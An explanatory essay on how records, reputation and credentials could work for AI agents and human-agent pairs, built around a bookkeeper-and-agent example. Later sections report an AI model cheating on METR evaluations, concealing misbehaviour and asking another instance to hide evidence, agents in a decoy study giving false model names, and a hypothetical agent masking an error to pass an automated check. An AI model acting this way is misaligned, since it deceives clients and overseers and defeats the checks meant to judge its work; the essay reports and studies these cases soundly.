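# Reputation and credentials for AI agents, and for people and agents who work together

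## Records, reputation, credentials and trust

People who hire strangers have long relied on reports from earlier customers and certification by recognised bodies. Online marketplaces began using software to gather and share customers' reports. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) defines a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour. An AI agent is a model, together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Agents now take jobs from clients who know neither the agent nor the operator, often with a person checking or finishing the work. Like people who hire strangers, these clients want to know how past jobs turned out.

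Suppose a bookkeeper and an AI agent have closed 200 client accounts together. The agent drafted the entries, the bookkeeper reviewed them, and 190 of the accounts needed no later correction. A new client is thinking of hiring them both, but she also wonders whether the agent could do the work alone, to save the bookkeeper's fee.

The 200 accounts are good evidence of how the two would perform if hired together, because the same parties would do the same work in the same way, and so far they have succeeded 95 percent of the time. As with any hire based on past work, the client still has to make some assumptions, here that her books resemble the earlier ones and that "no later correction" means there was no error, rather than one nobody found.

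The pair's record is much weaker evidence for hiring the agent alone. Suppose 10 of the 200 accounts they completed needed correction later. The agent may have got 10 wrong and the bookkeeper noticed none of them, or it may have got 100 wrong and the bookkeeper repaired 90. Working alone, the agent would have produced 190 good accounts in the first case and 100 in the second, but the client sees the same figures in both. More jobs of the same kind would not help her, because 1,900 successes in 2,000 are just as ambiguous. She needs different evidence, such as the agent's drafts before review.

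### Four terms

A record is the stored history of jobs and their outcomes for a person, an agent, or a pair (one particular person working with one particular agent). The bookkeeper and the agent have a joint record because they did the jobs together and only their combined result was scored.

Reputation is what others can learn about a party from its record. It is often condensed into a score such as "95 percent", which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A pair with 19 successes in 20 jobs has the same score as a pair with 190 in 200, but a tenth of the evidence. In *Tempting the Agent*, a theoretical model of markets for AI agents, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) therefore track both the level of a reputation and its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence that supports it. They assume that customers entrust more work to an agent as either one rises.

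A single score also doesn't show what kind of work earned it. Jøsang (2007) writes in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that trust has a scope, meaning it applies to a specific purpose or domain of action. Success at closing accounts, for example, is weak evidence of skill at tax advice. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) similarly argues for keeping track records of public figures' statements by topic.

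A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about a subject, which a third party can check. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard for digital credentials. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) defines a credential as a set of claims by one entity, and a verifiable credential as one that adds cryptographic proof of who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose the platform that hosted the bookkeeping jobs signs the statement "200 accounts closed, 190 without correction". The client can check the signature herself, but she can't use it to check the count. Under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a credential can pass verification and still contain false claims, such as a wrong count by a careless platform.

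Trust is a relying party's own decision about how much to risk on someone in a given task. The relying party is whoever consults a record or credential before deciding. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to people and AI systems, defines reputation as a public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator (the party handing over the task) sets for the context. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. Two relying parties can also read the same record correctly and decide differently. A café owner might accept a one-in-twenty chance of a correction because it would only be an afternoon's nuisance, while a company about to show its accounts to a lender might not.

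The same framework also defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the other party can do the task as intended. This is slightly different from a threshold, which is the level the belief has to reach. Jøsang calls the belief "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend on someone in a particular situation "decision trust". He illustrates the difference with an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person who thinks the rope might snap refuses to climb down it in a fire drill. With the same opinion of the rope, that person climbs down it in a real fire because the alternative is worse. Decision trust therefore depends on stakes and alternatives that no record contains.

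Trust can also depend on private knowledge. Jøsang gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which makes sense when the speaker has dealt with the person directly. A client who has worked with the bookkeeper for ten years may reasonably give that experience more weight than the accounts of 200 strangers.

### From a job to a decision

Between the finished accounts and the client's decision lie six steps, and different parties control them.

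1. An identity does a job. Outcomes need a name to attach to, which may be a legal person, an account on a platform or a cryptographic key. In the example it is the pair's account on the platform, with the bookkeeper and the agent's operator behind it.

2. Someone judges the result. On eBay, the auction site, the trading partner does this. For delegated tasks, Tomašev and colleagues list a pass-or-fail flag, a numerical scale and written comments, which may come from the delegator or from a trusted third party. The judge of the 200 accounts is whoever went through the books afterwards and either corrected them or left them alone, perhaps without knowing that this counted as a verdict.

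3. Someone stores the judgement, usually the platform. Whoever holds the record also controls who may use it. Amazon at first let its users import their eBay ratings; according to Resnick and colleagues, eBay protested that the ratings were proprietary, and Amazon stopped.

4. Someone combines the results. In 2000 eBay displayed positive ratings minus negative ones, while Amazon displayed an average. By eBay's method the bookkeeper and agent would score 180, and so would a pair with 180 good jobs and no bad ones. An average would separate the two pairs at once, but it would fail to separate 190 successes in 200 from 19 in 20.

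5. An issuer may sign a summary. The issuer could be the platform, an auditor or a professional body. The party that keeps the resulting credential and presents it to others is its holder, and Bernstein and colleagues note that a holder can leave out claims that are irrelevant to the occasion. Many systems skip this step. Its attraction is portability: the blogger sphelps, in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, imagines a ride-sharing agent that arrives on a new platform with a signed rating of 4.8 out of 5 across 100 rides. That would get round the dispute between eBay and Amazon only if the old platform agreed to sign.

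6. The relying party acts. The client hires the pair, turns it down, or hires it on conditions, for instance that her own accountant checks the first month. The more she trusts the pair, the less she has to spend on checking, and the job she gives it becomes entry 201.

### Marketplace feedback and professional licensing

Marketplace feedback addresses a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, they will not pay full price, so good sellers leave and the market fills with "lemons". eBay responded to this problem with its Feedback Forum, where buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale and add a short comment. The running total appeared next to each party's screen name, which could be a pseudonym. Even if a buyer never dealt with the same seller again, later buyers would read her feedback, so the seller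 had a reason to treat her well. Resnick and colleagues name three conditions for this to work: the parties must be around long enough to expect future dealings, feedback on present dealings must be visible later, and people must use that feedback when they decide whom to trust.

They also thought that such systems "shouldn't work in theory", because leaving feedback takes effort and criticising someone invites retaliation. Early data partly support this worry. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined eBay transactions from 1999 and found that users left feedback more than half the time, and that it was almost always positive, more often than anyone could reasonably expect. Sellers did retaliate against critical buyers with bad ratings, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. Even so, the profiles in the 1999 data predicted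 sellers' later performance, although eBay's own net score was far from the best predictor that Resnick and Zeckhauser could find. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) built a model of how buyers rate and fitted it to a survey and to eBay data. After 25 transactions, buyers in the model identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time, even with biased ratings. This figure is calculated from the model rather than observed in real buyers, but it is consistent with the older finding that skewed feedback can still carry information.

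Professional licensing bodies assess people before they start work. They set a standard, examine candidates, register those who pass and can strike them off for misconduct. Britain's Medical Act of 1858 created a national register so that the public could tell qualified doctors from unqualified ones. In 1896 New York became the first American state to reserve the title of certified public accountant for people who met its requirements. A licence is a credential in the sense above, and Bernstein and colleagues give driving licences and university degrees as everyday examples of credentials.

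A client can learn from an accountant's licence that he met a minimum standard on some past date and is still on the register, but not how his last 200 jobs went. Marketplace feedback covers those jobs but comes from customers, who may be poor judges of technical work. A café owner can see that her accounts arrived on time but may not know whether the depreciation is right. A licence is also tied to a legal identity, so an accountant who loses it cannot simply register again under another name, as he could on a pseudonymous marketplace.

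### Where AI agents differ

Agents can be copied in what sphelps calls "limitless numbers", so an operator can run one instance today and a thousand tomorrow. If the copies share a model, instructions and tools, a record that 50 of them earned together may describe any one of them fairly well. No human professional can pass on a track record this way. Such copies also share any fault in the original, so a client who divides her work among ten of them does not reduce her risk from that fault.

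An agent also changes when its operator updates the model. The bookkeeper is much the same person in June as in January, but the agent may have kept its name and received a new model overnight. In that case, some or all of the 200 accounts describe a system that no longer exists. Twenty-five transactions may be enough to learn what a seller is like, but only if the seller stays the same throughout.

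New identities cost almost nothing, which was a problem even before AI agents. Resnick and colleagues observed that a user can erase all earlier feedback by registering again under another pseudonym, a move known as whitewashing. They argued that newcomers should therefore be distrusted until they have paid an entry fee or accepted worse terms at the start. The alternative is to stop people from acquiring a second name. Agents make the problem worse because software can create and run the identities, including many at once under one hidden owner (Sybil identities). In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent with a valuable reputation can profit from it by cheating once and then start again under a new name. Doing so means paying any fee for the new name, losing future business, and having to win customers back. If a newcomer can win customers quickly and nobody can trace the owner, the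 threat of a ruined reputation does little to deter cheating.

Finally, an agent's results often include human work that the client never sees. An operator may have staff who repair the agent's drafts before delivery. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related case, in which a contractor may not want to reveal its own supplier to its client. Human professionals rely on juniors too, but when an accountant signs off a junior's work, the client is buying that arrangement and will get it again next time. An agent's operator can withdraw the reviewers, or give them ten times as many jobs, without changing the agent's name or score. The client in the example is fairly well placed because she knows that there is a bookkeeper. If the operator had presented the same 190 successes as the agent's own, she would have had no reason to ask what the agent could do without him.

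## What a record is attached to

The platform that hosted the 200 accounts has to file them under some name. It could choose the agent's account, the model inside the agent, the company that operates the agent, the bookkeeper, or the bookkeeper and agent as a pair. All of these took part in every job, so the choice matters only once one of them changes and the others stay the same.

| Subject of the record | The record stays valid if | The record misleads if |
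|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key (the secret code that controls the agent's account) | the same party holds the key and runs the same agent behind it | another party gets the key, or the holder changes the agent |
| Model version | the model moves to another account or server with a similar set-up | the instructions, tools or human reviewers change |
| Whole assembly of model, instructions and tools | the assembly moves intact to a new key or owner | any part of it changes |
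| Operator | the operator changes models but keeps its standards for choosing and checking them | its standards, management or line of work change |
| Human partner | the person changes employer or platform but does the same work with a similar agent | the person gets a different agent, or far more work to review |
| Pair | both stay and divide the work as before | either one changes, or the person checks less carefully |

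A record attached to a narrower subject allows more exact predictions but goes out of date sooner. If the 200 accounts took 50 weeks and the operator edited the agent's instructions every week, each version of the agent closed only four accounts on average. Someone then has to decide how much the results of earlier versions still count.

A record can have several subjects at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for single "instances" of an AI system, each roughly one user's session with it. Each identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and can link to past incidents involving the instance, the user, that version of the system or all its versions. If the underlying model changes, the system part should change too. A fine-tuned system (one given further training) would also get a new identifier, linked to the original.

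### Three changes behind the same name

Suppose the operator switches to a cheaper model after the 200th account. A record filed under the agent's account or its key would still show 95 percent. A record filed under the model version or the whole assembly would stop at 200, and a new one would start at zero. The operator's record would continue, which is reasonable because the operator chose to cut costs and clients may want to hold it responsible for the results.

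The pair's record is harder to interpret after the agent is replaced. Suppose the old agent got 20 of 200 accounts wrong and the bookkeeper caught half of those errors, leaving 10 and making the pair 95 percent accurate. If the new agent gets 60 of 200 wrong and he still catches half, 30 errors remain and the pair's accuracy drops to 85 percent. A record of these results under his name alone would show him getting worse, even though he catches the same share of errors as before.

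In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover its language model, although agents can behave very differently depending on the model. Another participant replied that services which need a particular model can arrange technical checks for it, and that otherwise "it is fine to simply rely on reputation". But if an agent's model has been swapped, its reputation is out of date, and clients will find out only after enough jobs have gone wrong.

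In the second case the developer silently updates the model while the operator changes nothing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), safety policies and servers while operators' software keeps calling the same address. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, so an agent that used it would have had a new model about every two months. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to version 3.8 on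 8 October 2026. Providers disclose such changes in changelogs and on deprecation pages, but the model's responses don't reveal them.

Choosing a dated version helps, but the provider can still change the hidden instructions, safety filters or routing around the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider check that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. The model name in each reply is only the provider's assertion. Replicate, a company that hosts models, does better by identifying each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A user who noted the code can check later that the files are identical. Technical obstacles therefore probably don't explain why the other companies don't disclose this information. Their survey covers what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they change a model without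 announcing it.

*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that operators run automatic tests and block any update that falls below their standards. That works for updates an operator can refuse. For other updates, the operator would have to repeat the tests regularly, for instance by running the same practice accounts through the agent every month.

In the third case, the operator sells the agent's account. If the buyer also gets the software and keeps the bookkeeper, the work may go on as before, and the old results are still a good guide to it. If the buyer gets only the login, he can use it to run any agent, without a bookkeeper. Either way, someone else now answers for the results. Chan and colleagues suggest that users may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation, but a seller who is leaving the business doesn't have that worry. If the platform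 knows who the operator is, it could file the record under the operator, and the record would stay with the seller. But if someone buys the whole company and replaces its management, the record would pass to the new managers.

### Keys, cards and credentials

The simplest technical identity for an agent is a pair of cryptographic keys. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard that needs no central registration authority. The agent's controller generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It then creates a unique identifier and a document containing the public key, which anyone can look up. To check an agent, a verifier sends it a new random number, the agent signs the number with its private key, and the verifier tests the signature against the public key. An impostor can't reuse an old signature because the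 number is different each time.

A successful check proves that whoever replied controls the private key. It doesn't show which model is running, who owns the agent, or how many other identifiers the owner has. The key holder can also update the document, for example to replace a stolen key. A seller could install the buyer's key the same way, leaving the identifier and any record filed under it unchanged. An agent can also pass the key check and still misrepresent its current state, so Xu and colleagues add a second challenge in which the agent must present evidence of its current context or workload.

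An agent card describes an agent's abilities so that other agents can read about them before giving it work. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for communication between agents, uses these cards. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security group Trustwave SpiderLabs, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the available tasks without breaking any identity check. A card shows only what someone has claimed about the agent, so a client should treat it as an advertisement.

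Other credentials bind an agent to a person or business. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens, which are small pieces of signed data. The first is the ordinary ID token that identifies a user at login. The second is an agent-ID token, which describes the agent and can include its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. A service that checks all three can verify that the user authorised the agent to take these actions, but not whether the agent does them well. The delegation token can include a hash of the agent-ID token, which lets a service detect edits to the agent's description, but not a change of model that leaves the description the same.

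Payment companies have since built narrower versions of this idea. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate agents. The paper also proposes checking at every transaction that the agent still has authority and is within its spending limits. The scheme also covers human delegates, so in principle a firm could check the bookkeeper and his agent against the same rules.

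Companies also sell "Know Your Agent" services, which detect agents or establish who is behind them, and banks are an obvious market. According to Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents*, most outside agents in American customers' accounts log in with the customer's password, so the bank can't tell them from the customer. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. In October 2026 the identity-verification company Socure launched a service that detects agents and rates them separately on identity, authorisation and risk. The risk rating draws on the history of the operator and of the person or business the agent acts for, so it is partly a record attached to them.

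Socure also plans a credential that ties an agent to a verified person or business. Biometric Update gives its general release date as the second quarter of 2027, but Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* gives the first quarter. The company claims 99.99 percent accuracy in identifying well-known consumer agents, based on its own controlled tests. Even if the figure holds up elsewhere, recognising an agent doesn't show whether it can close accounts correctly.

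### Finding out which model is running

A client could ask the agent for the name of its model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, provide the largest count of such answers here, though from an unusual setting. They built decoy computer services that appeared to hold valuable passwords and keys, and set agents running 15 different models to attack them. Three of the decoys required the model's name before releasing anything. They rejected obvious placeholders and the names of retired models, and one rejected the first two complete answers regardless of content, so many agents tried repeatedly.

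Of the 16,925 declarations that the decoys recorded, 7,854 named a model other than the one making the declaration. Many named retired models such as GPT-4o, and others were placeholders as short as the letter "x". In one run, an agent using Grok-4.6 declared itself 123 times under 69 different strings and gave its true name once. Persistent agents like this one account for a large share of the total. In 89 percent of runs the agent gave its true name at some point, and in 32 percent it gave at least one false name. The agent gave its true name first in 76 percent of runs, which is the closest figure to what a client would get by asking once.

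These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary commerce. A bookkeeping agent doesn't break into systems, and its clients don't keep rejecting its answers. But a dishonest operator who has swapped models would need only a few lines of text to hide it. In another of the experiments, Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models in their prompts to give a particular false name, and the agents obeyed in 92 percent of runs.

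Writing style is harder to disguise than a name. When the agents lied about their names, a classifier that compared their prose with earlier samples from all of those models on the same decoy still identified the right model in 77 percent of runs. In the wider test with 15 models, style alone identified the right one only 45 percent of the time on one decoy and 54 percent on another. A style match might therefore justify suspicion, but it is hardly reliable enough to void a record.

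Researchers have also developed tests for model substitution, in which a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard to detect from outside. A provider can serve a compressed copy that behaves almost like the original, mix answers from the real and substitute models, or recognise test questions and answer those with the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the advertised model that the tester runs locally. If the two models are the same, the provider's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of the copy's answers. The queries look like ordinary use, so the provider has trouble recognising them.

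Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, and a sensitive test may flag these differences as fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for them by calibrating its test on a range of legitimate set-ups. The test stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services. It needed a few hundred requests, costing cents, to detect substitution in 10 percent of responses. Like the test by Zhu and colleagues, it involves running a model locally, which is a serious restriction when the developer keeps the weights secret.

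Substitution seems to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three resellers who claimed to offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Eleven failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. They also chose the resellers partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to others. An operator who buys from such a reseller could be running the wrong model without knowing it.

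All the substitution tests require someone to question the model directly. A client who sees only finished accounts can't do that, so she depends on the operator or the platform to run the tests.

### Operator or version

The case for attaching records to the operator is that it chooses the model, instructions and reviewers and can be held responsible for them. Gatta and colleagues point out that an identifiable business that commits misconduct can face legal liability, contractual penalties and exclusion from a platform, as well as a lower rating. The operator also usually outlasts the models it uses, so its record has time to grow.

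A record attached to the operator can be a poor guide to the next job. Suppose an operator's old version closed 950 of 1,000 accounts correctly and its new one has closed 35 of 50 correctly. The operator's overall score is still nearly 94 percent, but a client who hires it today gets the version that succeeds 70 percent of the time. She would see this if each version had its own record. But then every release would start with an empty one, and an operator could escape a bad record by announcing a new version.

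*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes a third position, that an agent's identity lies in its memory and stored state, so its operator can replace the model and surrounding software without creating a new agent. This suits a user who wants her assistant to remember last month's unfinished work. But the paper accepts that the model and software shape the agent's current abilities, so after a replacement a client can get worse accounts from what is, in this sense, the same agent. *Governable Individuals* (2026), on agents that keep learning, makes the corresponding objection to registered names, that "the name outlives the substrate it named".

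It is sensible to record both. *AICID* (2026), a proposed identifier for AI systems that contribute to research, lists the base model and version next to the human operator. A bookkeeping platform could do the same and add the bookkeeper's name to any job he reviewed. Clients could then use the version's results to judge how well the work is likely to go, and the operator's history to judge what will happen if it goes badly. If nobody can confirm the version, the platform should at least record the date of each job so that clients can compare it with the provider's changelog.

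### The privacy cost of a named person

A company that sells bookkeeping loses little by putting its name on its agents, but a private person's named agent can leave a trail of purchases, journeys and enquiries. Chan and colleagues warn that even an identifier without a name could expose its user, because the times and details of an agent's activities may reveal who it belongs to. They also worry that services could rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly refuse some of them, or that advertisers could track agents as they track people with cookies. They would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when an agent interacts with critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists when to link IDs to users as an open question.

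In a webinar covered by Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the identity company Indicio gives the example of an agent that books a family's travel. If the agent shows the same key to every airline and hotel, those businesses can track where the family goes. If they all check the agent against a central list, whoever runs the list sees every booking. Indicio, which sells an alternative, proposes that the agent disclose only what each task requires and use a separate connection for each business, so that nobody can link the connections.

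This protects the family but makes it harder to build a record. If the airline and the hotel can't tell they are dealing with the same agent, they can't combine their experience of it. A platform could solve this by verifying the operator's identity privately, keeping one record, and showing clients only that a verified person stands behind the agent. It could release the name in a dispute. The platform would then hold a database linking every agent to its owner, and Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a database and governments could demand access to it.

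## How outcomes are judged and recorded

Once the platform knows whose name to file a job under, it has to decide whether the job went well. It counted each of the 200 accounts as a success if nobody later corrected the books. It could instead have asked the agent, asked the client, checked the books with a program, or paid a second accountant to review them. These methods differ in cost and could easily have produced different numbers of successes.

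### Five sources of a verdict

The agent's own report costs almost nothing and arrives with the finished work, but it misses every error the agent didn't notice. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent may also hide errors it did notice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR, the model had tried to get another instance to hide the evidence. This doesn't show how often a bookkeeping agent would do the same, but it is a good reason not to let one grade itself. An agent's admissions of failure are more useful than its claims of success, because it has little to gain from inventing them.

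A client rating takes a minute or two and usually arrives within days. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes a large online labour market where employers have 14 days to rate a worker. Many bookkeeping errors take longer than that to come to light. Skills and quality of work make up 40 percent of the score. The other 60 percent covers availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation, which clients can judge for themselves. A prompt and polite agent could get five stars on all four and two stars on skills and quality, and still average 3.8. Customers also rate a product more favourably when they think it was good value, according to *Harvesting Ratings*, so a cheap agent may outscore a better one that charges more.

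Once someone has written an automated check, running it takes seconds and costs little. A program can test whether debits equal credits, whether the books match the bank statement, and whether an invoice appears twice. It will catch errors that most café owners would miss, but only the kinds that somebody thought to test for. If the agent records the purchase of a new van as a repair, the books still balance, and these checks miss the error.

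In an expert review, a second accountant can either redo the month's accounts from the same receipts, which costs about as much as the original job, or mark the finished accounts against a list of requirements. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, used such lists in *UpBench* to mark AI work on 322 real Upwork jobs. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, each meant to take no more than a minute or two to check, so marking a job should take 40 minutes at most. The criteria leave out qualities such as polish and communication to keep marking quick and objective, so Yi and colleagues warn that a client might still reject work that passes. They didn't measure how often two experts would agree on the same work.

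The outcome months later can be the best evidence. A tax inspector or the client's year-end accountant goes through the books for reasons of their own and may find errors that everyone else missed. The platform spends little to get this evidence but has to wait for it, and by then the agent may be running a different model. The evidence also depends on someone looking, so some of the 190 successes may contain errors that nobody found. A correction can also be the client's fault, for instance if she found a missing receipt in August.

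A record can mix all of these, so it helps to mark which is which. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for AI agents in which each result carries a grade for the strength of the check behind it. The grade reflects how much the check reveals and how well it resists manipulation. For software, the paper ranks automated tests above a program that reads the code without running it, and an expert who tries to break the code above both. The paper does not test the system, and it lists the measurement of strength as an open problem. The order isn't fixed, since a client who is an accountant may give a better verdict than a program that only checks whether the columns add up.

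### What an entry should contain

Chishti and colleagues propose storing seven things about each job: the agent, the task, the type of check, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an "integrity" field for later disputes, reversals or penalties. Their entry has no separate field for the model version or for a human partner, and a record of the bookkeeper and his agent needs both. It also needs some measure of difficulty and stakes, or a pair that accepts only easy clients will look better than one that takes hard cases. Tomašev and colleagues list several task characteristics, and the most useful here are complexity, the seriousness of a failure, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it.

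An entry for one of the 10 accounts that needed correction might look like this.

| Field | Account 137 |
|---|---|
| Task type and difficulty | Monthly close for a café: 212 transactions, one currency, no payroll |
| Stakes | Figures feed the year-end tax return; the client can still correct them before filing |
| Who did what | Agent drafted all 212 entries; bookkeeper reviewed them and changed 6 |
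| Version | Dated name of the model; version 12 of the operator's instructions; list of tools |
| Who judged, and verdict | Platform's program: books match the bank statement. Client: five stars. Client's own accountant: one error, a new oven entered as a repair |
| Evidence | Agent's draft before review, final accounts, bank statement, accountant's note |
| Dates | Accepted 1 June 2026; delivered 5 June; program's check 5 June; client's rating 9 June; accountant's verdict 22 September |

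The three verdicts disagree, and the entry includes all of them. If the platform had recorded only the client's rating, account 137 would have counted as a success. If it had replaced the rating with the accountant's verdict, nobody could use the entry to learn how often five-star jobs contain errors.

The bookkeeper may have made some of the six changes because they preferred a different label for an expense, not because the original was a mistake. To find out, someone would have to compare the draft with the final accounts, which takes extra work and is possible only if the platform keeps the draft.

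The entry should also disclose any ties between the judge and the party being judged. For example, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. The client's accountant has no such tie to the bookkeeper or the operator.

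### Why ratings rise

Filippas and colleagues studied a labour market where the share of contracts rated a perfect five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. The work may have improved, so they also looked at measures of satisfaction that were less prone to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" in their written comments gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008, but 2.4 stars in 2015. For ten months the platform also collected private ratings, which it did not show to the worker or future employers. These fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 percent gave at least four stars in public.

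In their 2020 draft, Filippas and colleagues used the wording of the comments to estimate that more than half of the rise in ratings was inflation, meaning that raters gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. In the version published in 2022, they attributed "much of" the rise to inflation and reported that ratings rose in all five marketplaces they examined.

One explanation for high ratings is that employers are reluctant to give honest bad ones. A worker who gets a bad rating may complain or refuse to help later, and many employers don't want to damage someone's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a three-star rating harms a worker more, so fewer employers give one, and the normal rating rises further.

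A change on the platform made it possible to test this. After the ten months, the platform began to publish averages of the private ratings, in batches so that workers couldn't tell who had given which rating. Workers could hardly retaliate now, but the private ratings started to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Anonymity is therefore not enough to stop inflation if raters know that a bad rating will hurt someone.

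Clients may feel less of this reluctance towards software. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings are more spread out in less personal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon. If the same holds for AI agents, clients will rate an agent more harshly when it works alone than when a named bookkeeper delivers its work. Ratings would then overstate the quality of the pair's work relative to the agent's. This is only a guess based on their theory, but a platform could test it by having experts grade both kinds of work without knowing who did it.

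Platforms also have reasons to tolerate inflated ratings. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that must spend money to keep ratings accurate, and this cost alone can lead it to allow or even cause inflation. Rewards for top ratings, such as badges and better placement in search results, can distort ratings further. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their displayed scores and buyers who take this into account.

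To illustrate his result, suppose that, of 100 sellers, 20 honestly earn 5.0 stars and 18 of those are good, 30 earn 4.9 and 20 are good, and 50 earn 4.0 and 20 are good. A large bonus for a perfect score then leads nine in ten of the lower two groups to buy their way to 5.0. Now 92 sellers display 5.0, and 54 of them, or 59 percent, are good, which is barely above the 58 percent among all sellers. Two of the three sellers still at 4.9 are good, so 4.9 is now the better sign of a good seller, but it hardly helps buyers because only three sellers display it. The model assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest score are equally likely to cheat, and the result may fail if they aren't.

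This seems to conflict with the finding by Hui and colleagues that biased ratings can still identify a seller's type after 25 transactions, but a reader can allow for a bias that stays the same. She can't easily compare a 2.4 from 2008 with a 2.4 from 2015, and if nearly everyone has five stars, the ratings do little to distinguish them. A client should therefore compare a pair's ratings with those others earned for similar work in the same months.

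### Failures that leave no entry

Ratings also mislead when unhappy customers say nothing. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood used a statistical model to estimate how satisfied eBay traders were, drawing on the fact that both partners in a trade could report on it. According to a summary from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2008), they estimated that traders were dissatisfied about 21 percent of the time, though very dissatisfied less than 1 percent of the time. Yet 99 percent of the feedback was positive. Even if the 21 percent estimate is several points too high, most of the dissatisfaction went unrecorded.

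Abandoned jobs may be a bigger gap in the record. Suppose the pair took on 220 clients, and 20 of them left halfway through because the drafts were a mess. The platform counts only closed accounts, so its record still shows 95 percent. Counting the clients who left as failures would make it 190 in 220, or 86 percent. Private settlements have a similar effect, because the platform hears nothing more about a dispute once the operator refunds an angry client and she agrees not to pursue it.

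The platform can reduce this problem by opening an entry when the pair accepts a job rather than when they finish it. An abandoned job then remains as an entry with no verdict, and a client who sees 20 of these can ask why. Some will have innocent explanations, such as a café that closed. The entry should also record any refunds made through the platform.

Researchers who build tests from past work face the same gap. Yi and colleagues used 322 jobs, all of which a freelancer had completed and a client had paid for. This ensured that the tasks were feasible, but it excluded the vague or badly planned jobs that no one could finish, which agents will encounter on a real marketplace.

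### Passing the check without doing the work

If the agent can't work out why the books differ from the bank statement by 40 dollars, it can post 40 dollars to a holding account to make them match. The program that compares them will then pass the books, although the agent has only hidden the problem.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

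| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

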